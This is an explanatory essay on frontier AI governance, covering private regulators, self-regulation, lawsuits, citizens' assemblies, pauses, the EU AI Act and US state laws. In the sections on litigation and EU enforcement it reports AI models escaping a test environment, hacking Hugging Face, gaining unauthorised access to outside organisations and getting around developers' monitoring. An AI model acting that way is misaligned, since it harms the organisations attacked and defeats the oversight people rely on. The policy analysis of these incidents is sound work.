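Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw money and talent into better ways of regulating. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it causes a crash. They doubt that a public agency would invent such tools even if it could hire the engineers, because its staff would have less incentive to. The government would also have less to supervise, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

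Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, however, not 1,000. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, and a handful is not much better. If three private regulators shared six developers equally, each would have a strong incentive to be lenient, because annoying one of its two clients could halve its income. The government could limit this leniency by revoking licences, but it might hesitate to close one of only three regulators.

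Outcomes are also much harder to measure for frontier models than for cars. Crashes are frequent enough that a lax regulator's clients would soon stand out in the statistics. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be rare, so a lax regulator might have a perfect record for years. For drones, Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government could test a private regulator's procedures by trying to break into the systems itself. The government could attack frontier models in the same way, but it would then need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from private regulators.

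Voters would have much more say in a regulatory market than under the accord. A legislature could tighten the required outcome without redesigning any tests, and the private regulators would have to comply or lose their licences. This works only if the government funds its own oversight of those regulators. As a warning, Hadfield and Clark cite the Federal Aviation Administration's underfunded oversight of Boeing, which failed to prevent the 737 MAX disasters.

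### California's voluntary version

California has put part of this idea into law. The state Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and Governor Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency will direct a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Working groups will gather views on which safety standards to use.

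The framework is voluntary, so it lacks the third step of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A developer that expects a bad assessment can choose not to ask for one. Legislators had considered stronger incentives and stricter rules. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified. That would have been a strong reason to seek certification, but people injured by a wrongly certified model would have had to bear the loss. An analysis from the California Assembly describes another version, which would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, along with procedures for suspending auditors.

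A voluntary scheme may still be useful as a trial. Customers and insurers could start asking for assessments, and the state could learn which methods work before requiring any. This would answer the objection that early rules lock in the wrong requirements. California's voters can change the scheme's terms through their legislature, which could make assessment compulsory, as the report Newsom commissioned suggests. Until it does, developers can ignore the terms if they dislike them.

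### Self-regulation and the lessons of finance

The proposal for an industry body modelled on FINRA goes further than SB 813, because stockbrokers have little choice about joining FINRA. FINRA can investigate its members, decide cases against them, fine them and exclude them from the market, as the Cato Institute explains in a history of financial self-regulation.

Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed such a body for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also came to favour it. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a regulator closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, according to a Lawfare podcast.

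In the main reply, a Roosevelt Institute article called *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Graham Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations could be one piece of AI regulation "but never the entire thing". He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbent companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins, who is more suspicious of the companies' motives, objects in *Fear Itself* (2026) that they warn about their own technology and then ask for more room to regulate themselves. She wants public power over AI, with workers and civil society involved in the decisions.

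Financial history gives Steele's conclusion a good deal of support. Before the 2008 crisis, investors and regulators relied on private credit rating agencies to judge how risky securities were. Hadfield and Clark, who favour private regulators, treat these agencies as a warning, because the law shielded them from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them.

In 1996 FINRA's federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police its members properly. The reforms that followed gave representatives of the public a majority on its board. FINRA has now asked the SEC to let the industry have the majority instead, according to the blog post *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The episode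 suggests that a self-regulatory body needs a public supervisor, and that its safeguards can be challenged decades later, when few people remember the reason for them.

Defenders answer that industry capture threatens every kind of regulator. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, which a self-regulatory organisation would replace with a formal process open to the government and outside parties. Industry fees would also let the organisation pay market wages, because government salary limits would not apply. The wage argument is strong because the federal testing centre has to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies. The lobbying argument is weaker because a company could sit on the organisation's board and still lobby Congress.

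Steele and Thomas may be closer than they first appear, since Thomas wants federal supervision of the industry body and Steele accepts that such a body could have a narrow role. Both would disagree more with a City Journal article that presents self-regulation as the most promising path to sensible measures. By the article's own account, the companies would have to collaborate, which doesn't come naturally to an industry "wired for competition". Without a public agency behind it, an industry body could not compel a company that refused to join.

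Under the US Constitution, courts have generally required a public agency to supervise any private body that exercises regulatory power. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that the Constitution is an obstacle to creating such a regulator at all. Supervision also tends to grow. Congress gave the SEC wider powers over self-regulatory organisations in 1975, and the Cato Institute describes how authority then moved gradually from the private regulators to the agency. A private AI regulator set up as a light alternative to a government agency might likewise come to resemble one.

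Voters could change the terms of such a body only indirectly, by electing a president and a Congress that would make the supervising agency demand different rules. Conservatives have also complained about this indirectness. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier article in the paper that called these organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but says the model may suit AI, which changes faster than federal agencies usually write rules.

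### What existing law can order

General law is already in force, and it seems to worry the companies. Duball reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". When Trump announced the accord, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors.

He did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents or give testimony, with a court's help if necessary, but it cannot make the company change a model.

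To go further, the FTC would have to show that a company had deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If the FTC proved its case, it could order the company to stop the practice and seek fines if the company disobeyed. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and it has no power to license models before release. So it could not block a model's release just because the developer had failed to prove the model safe.

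The ban on deception gives voluntary commitments some indirect force. A developer may be breaking the law if it tells customers that an outside auditor checks its models when none does. But the FTC would be punishing the false statement, so a developer can avoid that risk by promising less.

Private lawsuits can reach further than the FTC in some respects. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action in San Francisco, alleging that the breach violated California's law against unauthorised computer access. According to Duball, they also use the state's recent frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously. The case therefore relies partly on new legislation. The computer-access law allows courts to award compensation and order a defendant to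 stop, but only after harm has occurred.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Under that law a court could order the defendants to stop an unfair practice and return money they gained from it. It could not award damages, impose fines in a private suit or set rules for developers outside the suit.

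The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. Judges may decline to issue an order if doing so would require them to settle complex policy questions. If the nonprofits won anyway, one court would have decided whether frontier development continues, without a vote in any legislature.

Export controls give the federal government a faster tool. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls this authority "unfettered" and opaque, and argues that an administration free to use it could ignore any new framework Congress enacts. So existing law can give officials too much discretion as well as too little power.

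Voters can change general law, and Californians have changed the law the nonprofits are using. Until 2004 anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public. That year voters approved Proposition 64, which limited private suits to people who had lost money or property. But the change applied to businesses of every kind. To alter the law for frontier developers alone, voters would need a new statute on AI, which most people in this camp hope to avoid.

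## The case for citizens' assemblies and a slower pace of development

Statutes and voluntary commitments leave the pace of AI development to politicians and executives. Some people trust neither group with that decision and want citizens chosen by lot to make it. Others want development to slow or stop until public institutions can control it. Many supporters make both demands, but neither requires the other, since an assembly could vote to speed up development and a parliament could order a pause on its own.

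### Why not leave the pace to elected governments?

One complaint about elected governments is that companies capture them. Politicians need campaign money and want to be re-elected, so a company that can fund them or their opponents gets a hearing that most people don't. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democratic innovation organisation DemNext, argued on the Denizen podcast that choosing assembly members by lot removes these incentives, because members have no campaign to fund and no re-election to seek. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas conclude from OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman that holding powerful corporations to account is too important to leave to directors the companies appoint, or to slow state regulators.

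The other complaint is that AI's effects cross national borders, while governments answer only to their own citizens. A model trained in California can help someone attack a hospital in São Paulo, whose residents have no vote in American elections. National governments also fear each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that this agreement can't stop the race, because Washington and Beijing each expect that slowing down would give the other an advantage.

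These complaints require different remedies. If the problem is campaign money, a national assembly would be enough, and an ordinary statute could give it power. Only the second complaint requires a global assembly. No existing institution could give such an assembly legal power over the United States and China, both of which can veto binding UN Security Council decisions.

### The assembly that Landemore and Tang propose

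Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, compare the AI race to a hunt that succeeds only if nobody leaves early, so they look for a way to reassure the participants instead of a world government to command them. Reassurance requires a witness whom all sides believe to verify that developers are keeping to an agreed pace. Amodei and Altman have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But the companies hire the evaluators and set the thresholds, as they do with the White House accord's auditors, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier developers and national governments.

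*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already argued for choosing members by lot, citing four EU panels of 200 randomly selected citizens as a precedent. If a global assembly of 1,000 people mirrored the world's population, about 180 members would be Indian, 170 Chinese and 40 American.

A body like that would take years to convene. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) proposes working toward it in three stages, so that something is in place if time runs short.

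1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models then turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months, with regional differences left visible.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They correct the draft and the reasons the models gave for it.
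3. Countries hold local and national citizens' assemblies, if possible with referendums. A global assembly, which the UN would convene, then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

The quickest stage is also the easiest to capture, because the companies whose conduct is in question would own the models that read and summarize the public's answers. Landemore acknowledges this, and also cites an investigation by The Economist that found leading models often express more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed. Landemore proposes having several models argue with each other and leave a record, and then having people check the result. The record would help, but the companies would still control every model in the argument.

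The assembly would be better at some decisions than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, proposes that assemblies decide how much risk a society accepts and for what purpose, set limits for emergencies in advance, and review decisions afterwards, while specialists diagnose technical incidents. For example, an assembly could ban the release of any model that can break into hospital networks unaided, and an agency would find out whether a particular model can.

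No court could enforce the resulting constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke and whose violators suffer damage to their reputations. Countries or companies that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research and to favourable supplies of chips and computing power. That threat would matter to a country that imports its chips, but much less to the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. Landemore admits that many signatories violate the Universal Declaration daily, but replies that there is currently no shared norm for AI at all. This is a good reason to start writing one. But the Declaration gained its influence over decades, and an assembly meant to set the pace of AI would need influence much sooner.

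### How much power an assembly has

Assemblies range from little more than a focus group to a body whose decisions nobody can veto. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) presents the Democracy Levels framework, which grades assemblies by the power they receive. The framework starts from a "unilateral authority", a company, agency or other body that can decide a matter without anyone else's approval. A democratic process can take over five roles from that authority, one more at each level.

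- **Level 1, informing.** The authority chooses a question, hears the public's answer and interprets it as it likes.
- **Level 2, specifying.** The process produces a finished decision. It takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand.
- **Level 3, binding.** The authority has no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the agreed remit.
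- **Level 4, initiating.** Binding processes start automatically when a certain condition is met, so the authority can't avoid a decision by never asking for one.
- **Level 5, metagovernance.** Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run.

At level 0, the authority does everything itself.

An assembly could consider, for example, how far a chatbot may go in persuading its users. At level 1, the assembly might recommend that the chatbot never try to change anyone's vote, but the company would write whatever rule it thought appropriate. At level 3, the assembly would write the rule and the company would have to apply it, even if customers preferred a pushier chatbot.

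A high level doesn't make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings regularly bind the company, but its members were never meant to represent the public. Giving a poor process more power can also bind everyone to a bad decision. The framework therefore has separate criteria for the quality of a process, including whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can really bind itself, and whether the public trusts the result.

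On this scale, a global constitution that no court can enforce would be at level 1 for any government that chose to ignore it.

### What happened when citizens deliberated about AI

Taiwan has run one of the best-known exercises. In 2024 criminals were using deepfakes of famous people, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, in online advertisements that cost victims millions. Tang recalls in an interview on the public archive SayIt (2026) that people polled individually wanted the government to stay away from censorship. Tang's ministry texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and thousands of people volunteered to discuss it. The ministry chose 447 respondents who statistically resembled the population, according to another of Tang's talks on SayIt.

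The participants met by video in 44 groups of about ten. As Tang describes it on SayIt, AI software in each room showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. It did not judge proposals. An idea advanced only if everyone in the group could live with it, which stopped the most drastic ones. In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers and can make them share liability for victims' losses.

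Discussion may have led many people who disliked censorship in principle to accept specific duties for platforms. But a poll of individuals and an agreement among volunteers don't measure how many people changed their minds. The rule that everyone must be able to live with a proposal also hides remaining disagreements. The rule worked on a topic where few people sympathise with the wrongdoers. A vote on the pace of AI would set people who hope for new medicines against people who fear for their jobs, and many groups might agree on nothing.

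Taiwan's success also depended on ordinary representative government. A ministry convened the assembly, and elected legislators made the law. This supports using assemblies to supplement parliaments, but not the claim that parliaments are too captured to act.

Companies have been freer to ignore what the public told them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and evaluate principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a research model on the results, and Landemore reports that its answers were less biased in some areas than those of the standard model. Ovadya and colleagues put the exercise at level 1 and note that one of the principles was used to train a model that customers used. But the exercise gave the public no right to be consulted again, and when Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January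 2026, a small internal team had written it with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

Small assemblies are also prone to sampling error. *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes a US assembly on high-risk AI in which 40 randomly selected residents of 21 states held eight days of video discussions. Even a perfectly random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a sample of 447. If 24 of the 40 had voted for a pause, a majority of Americans might still have opposed one. Larger assemblies reduce this error, but in remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang points out that even 10,000 members would leave most of the world uninvited. Tang would therefore give everyone else other ways to contribute.

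### Advice or a mandate

A citizens' assembly can only advise unless its decisions have legal force, which would require a mandate. Its randomly selected members have no obvious right to command anyone, and voters can't remove them if they decide badly.

Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. The comparison helps to show that an institution can recover from an imperfect start. But those constitutions came with governments that could enforce them and, eventually, elections through which people could demand a correction, while a global assembly would have neither at first.

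A national citizens' assembly can get its mandate from elected bodies. In Ireland, an assembly recommended lifting the constitutional ban on abortion, the government called a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018. But this arrangement can easily fail. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some of them, and parliament weakened others. Legislators who want an assembly's decision on AI to count should therefore commit themselves by statute before the assembly meets. A later majority could repeal the statute, but it would have to do so openly.

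Who sets an assembly's options also matters. *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, also in Tech Policy Press, proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. That would give them far more time to learn than most assemblies allow. But they would select three AI constitutions from a pool supplied partly by frontier developers, which would give companies back some of the influence that selection by lot was supposed to remove.

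### A pause until oversight exists

In five 2026 polls, 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The argument for a pause is that AI systems are improving faster than legislatures can write laws and agencies can hire inspectors. Recursive self-improvement could quickly widen this gap. A pause would give institutions time to catch up.

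Some of the people building frontier models want that option. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that society may need to buy time to address new risks and strengthen oversight. Without calling for an immediate pause, it asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for buying that time.

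Others call for a pause or a ban, and they differ on what should end it. Marchers in London, pictured in Gardels (2026), *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, wanted development to pause until legislation provided safety measures and democratic controls. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

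Each condition has a weakness. Anyone can check whether a law has passed, but even a weak law would end the pause. Scientific consensus and public support are more demanding, but somebody has to decide when they exist. A better condition would depend on facts that outsiders can verify. For example, a pause could end once a regulator had inspectors inside every frontier developer, could order a shutdown within days, and had several years of guaranteed funding. Developers would then lose money until oversight was in place, which would give them a reason to help create it, but also to lobby for the cheapest inspectors that met the condition. A citizens' assembly might be useful here, because its members could judge whether the public was satisfied and would have no financial stake in the answer.

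Some advocates doubt that society could wait and regain control later. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, which favours a pause, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default end liberal democracy even if engineers succeeded in aligning it. Whoever commanded such a system might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers, in which case the public couldn't correct its mistake at the next election.

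Critics worry that a pause would delay medicines and other benefits, and that a society that stopped development might never restart it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the second fear strange, since people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. Grace also thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little. That argument is convincing if a catastrophe is reasonably likely, but much less so to somebody who puts the chance at one in a million.

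Tang would reduce the drawbacks of a slower pace by slowing only part of the field. In a September 2026 interview (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026), Tang compared AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang said translation, which is known to be safe, should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for systems beyond our understanding should go to safe uses instead. This would work for specialised tools but is harder to apply to a frontier model, because the same model can translate a letter and write code for a cyberattack.

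### Pausing without the means to pause

The most awkward objection is that a pause requires somebody to know who is training frontier models and have the power to stop them, which are the abilities the pause is meant to allow time to develop. If a public body already had both, much of the reason for pausing would disappear. Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators doesn't solve this problem. He compares them to bank examiners, but David Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Anna August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, suspects that slowing the race may be impossible and looks instead for oversight that doesn't need the industry's permission.

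*Pacing the Frontier* accepts that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier, and it asks governments to build those tools before trying to slow it. This position is consistent, but development would continue while they did so.

Advocates of an earlier pause can answer that stopping AI takes less skill than regulating it. A regulator that licenses models must judge how dangerous each one is, while a regulator enforcing a pause mainly has to find large training runs and order them to end. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 suggests that officials can act quickly with powers they already have.

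However, that order cut off access to finished models at one company and did not restrict training. A limit on large training runs would also miss gains that developers make without new training. So a crude pause could probably begin before good oversight existed, at least within one country, but more progress would escape it each month. The delay would do little good unless legislators used it to hire the inspectors and write the law.

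## Whether control needs binding legal authority, and how to tell when it is missing

A pause, a safety standard or a citizens' assembly's verdict limits developers only if they have to obey it. But developers sometimes hold back a model without being ordered to. How much difference legal force makes therefore depends on whether current laws could make an unwilling developer comply, and on how well developers have kept promises that nobody could enforce.

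In the earlier example, a developer has an unreleased model that can break into hospital networks. An agency that wants to delay the release against the developer's wishes needs six things, and it cannot do so if any one of them is missing.

1. A clear duty. The developer must be failing to do something the law requires, such as reducing the risk of cyberattacks. If the law only requires a published safety plan, a developer with a poor plan has broken no rule.
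2. Jurisdiction. The law has to cover this company and this activity. A law about models on sale may not cover one that only the developer's staff use.
3. Power to demand information. The agency must be able to get the test results, and sometimes the model itself, when the developer would rather keep them.
4. Power to order changes or a halt.
5. A penalty that matters. Disobeying has to cost the developer more than obeying.
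6. Survival in court. The order has to stand when the developer's lawyers challenge it.

Those lawyers need to find only one gap in the legal authority. Of the older laws already discussed, export controls contain no clear duty to make a model safe, and consumer protection law gives no power to halt a model just because it is dangerous.

### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a complete chain. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks they pose. According to European Commission guidance, the rules cover any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

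According to the Commission's website, Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. In each request, the Commission must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if a model may pose a risk to the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, and the Commission can also appoint independent experts to do it.

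The European Commission followed with detailed rules in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They let the Commission ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which is useful because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass the test.

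Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that breaks the Act's rules, misleads the Commission or denies it access to a model.

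The July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, on two conditions. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must suggest at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. The danger from the hospital-hacking model would therefore not be enough without evidence of a breach, such as the developer skipping a proper risk assessment.

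This emergency power may also be the part most open to challenge in court, because it appears only in the regulation and not in the four articles of the Act. The Commission adopted the regulation under its authority to settle "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fining procedures, and a developer shut out of the market could argue that a ban goes beyond such arrangements. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it act sooner.

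Fines have a firmer legal basis, since the Act itself provides for them. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a developer that appeals risks paying more.

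Even an unchallenged ban would apply only in the EU. The developer could keep training the model in California and selling it in Brazil. A company with many European customers would probably prefer to fix the model, but the Commission can't make it stop the training.

### What the Commission has done so far

Reports place the first use of these powers anywhere from late August to October 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the best-supported date, 24 August. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer who saw the AI Office's supervision at first hand and whose firm represents model developers. That date also fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which on 26 August quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the Commission had used its powers for the first time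 that week.

The first of the later dates is 1 September, when Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies, probably the same requests. The second is from a further round about particular incidents. By 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped their control.

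In its August requests, the Commission asked some leading developers how they stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv reports that these included companies that had not answered the Commission's informal questions, which is some evidence that the Commission needed the legal power.

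The October round concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

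By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or restricted a model.

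If the EU tries to act, the first dispute will probably be about jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the EU can punish a developer for a flaw in a product on sale but not for an experiment that gets into someone else's computers. The exemption makes much more sense for contained university research than for a test that attacks a real company, and the EU may have to amend the Act if the courts decide that it exempts both.

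The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, want the Commission to use every measure available to it, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU also needs the capacity to check those declarations.

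### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed laws with more modest powers. The table compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, based on Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws place their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

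| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, file a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
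| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None |

New York nearly had a much stronger law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It required annual independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the March 2026 amendments dropped the ban and the audits and cut the fines by 90%.

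Without the ban, developers largely define their own main duty. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If the framework forbids the release of any model that can break into hospital networks, the developer can delete that rule, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

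New York has one rule that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. A developer that files and pays satisfies the rule however dangerous its model is.

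The reporting duties also have a gap. Both states count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, match New York's almost word for word. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify on that ground, because it damaged computers but injured no one. It might still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a state regulator could well learn about a serious escape through the news, not from the developer.

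The state laws are clearer than the AI Act about internal use of models. New York requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, so there is no dispute about whether a research exemption applies. The developer must also normally send the regulator a summary of its risk assessments every three months. New York's regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, which California's law doesn't allow its officials to do.

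Only public officials can enforce New York's RAISE Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the Act gives private citizens no right to sue under it and lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm. An injured person can still sue under older laws, which the Act leaves in place.

Illinois will require the kind of audit that New York removed. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor may find violations that a developer would never report. But auditors can't take a model off the market, and their audits will be only as demanding as the standard they apply.

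### Two Supreme Court rulings

Congress could give a federal regulator the power to halt a model, as the bills described earlier would. Two Supreme Court rulings affect how well that power would work.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), owners of herring boats challenged a fisheries agency's rule that made them pay for some of the observers who checked their catches. Federal law let the agency put observers on board but was unclear about who should pay for them. For forty years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine, so judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

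An AI law could easily produce the same dispute. Suppose Congress lets a regulator place examiners inside AI companies but doesn't say who pays for them, or lets it block the "deployment" of unsafe models without defining the word. The regulator might reasonably decide that deployment includes use by a developer's own staff. If a judge disagreed, the developer could keep using an unsafe model to do its research.

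Under the ruling, agencies have more discretion on questions of fact. Judges still tend to defer to an agency's factual findings, such as whether a model can break into a hospital network, if the agency supports them with evidence. Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to define a term, within limits that judges enforce. A halt order is therefore safest in court when the statute plainly defines the condition that triggers it and leaves the agency to determine whether a model meets that condition.

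The later ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, arose from President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. For decades Congress had protected members of such commissions from dismissal without good cause. According to Kornbluh and Sunstein, presidents can now dismiss most regulators at will, except those at the Federal Reserve. A new AI regulator would keep all its legal powers, but the president could dismiss its head for using them against a favoured company.

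At-will dismissal can help democratic control as well as harm it, because voters elect the president but not the commissioners. A president who campaigned on stricter AI rules could replace a regulator who refused to enforce them. But voters weigh dozens of issues when they choose a president, and a dismissal can take effect within hours.

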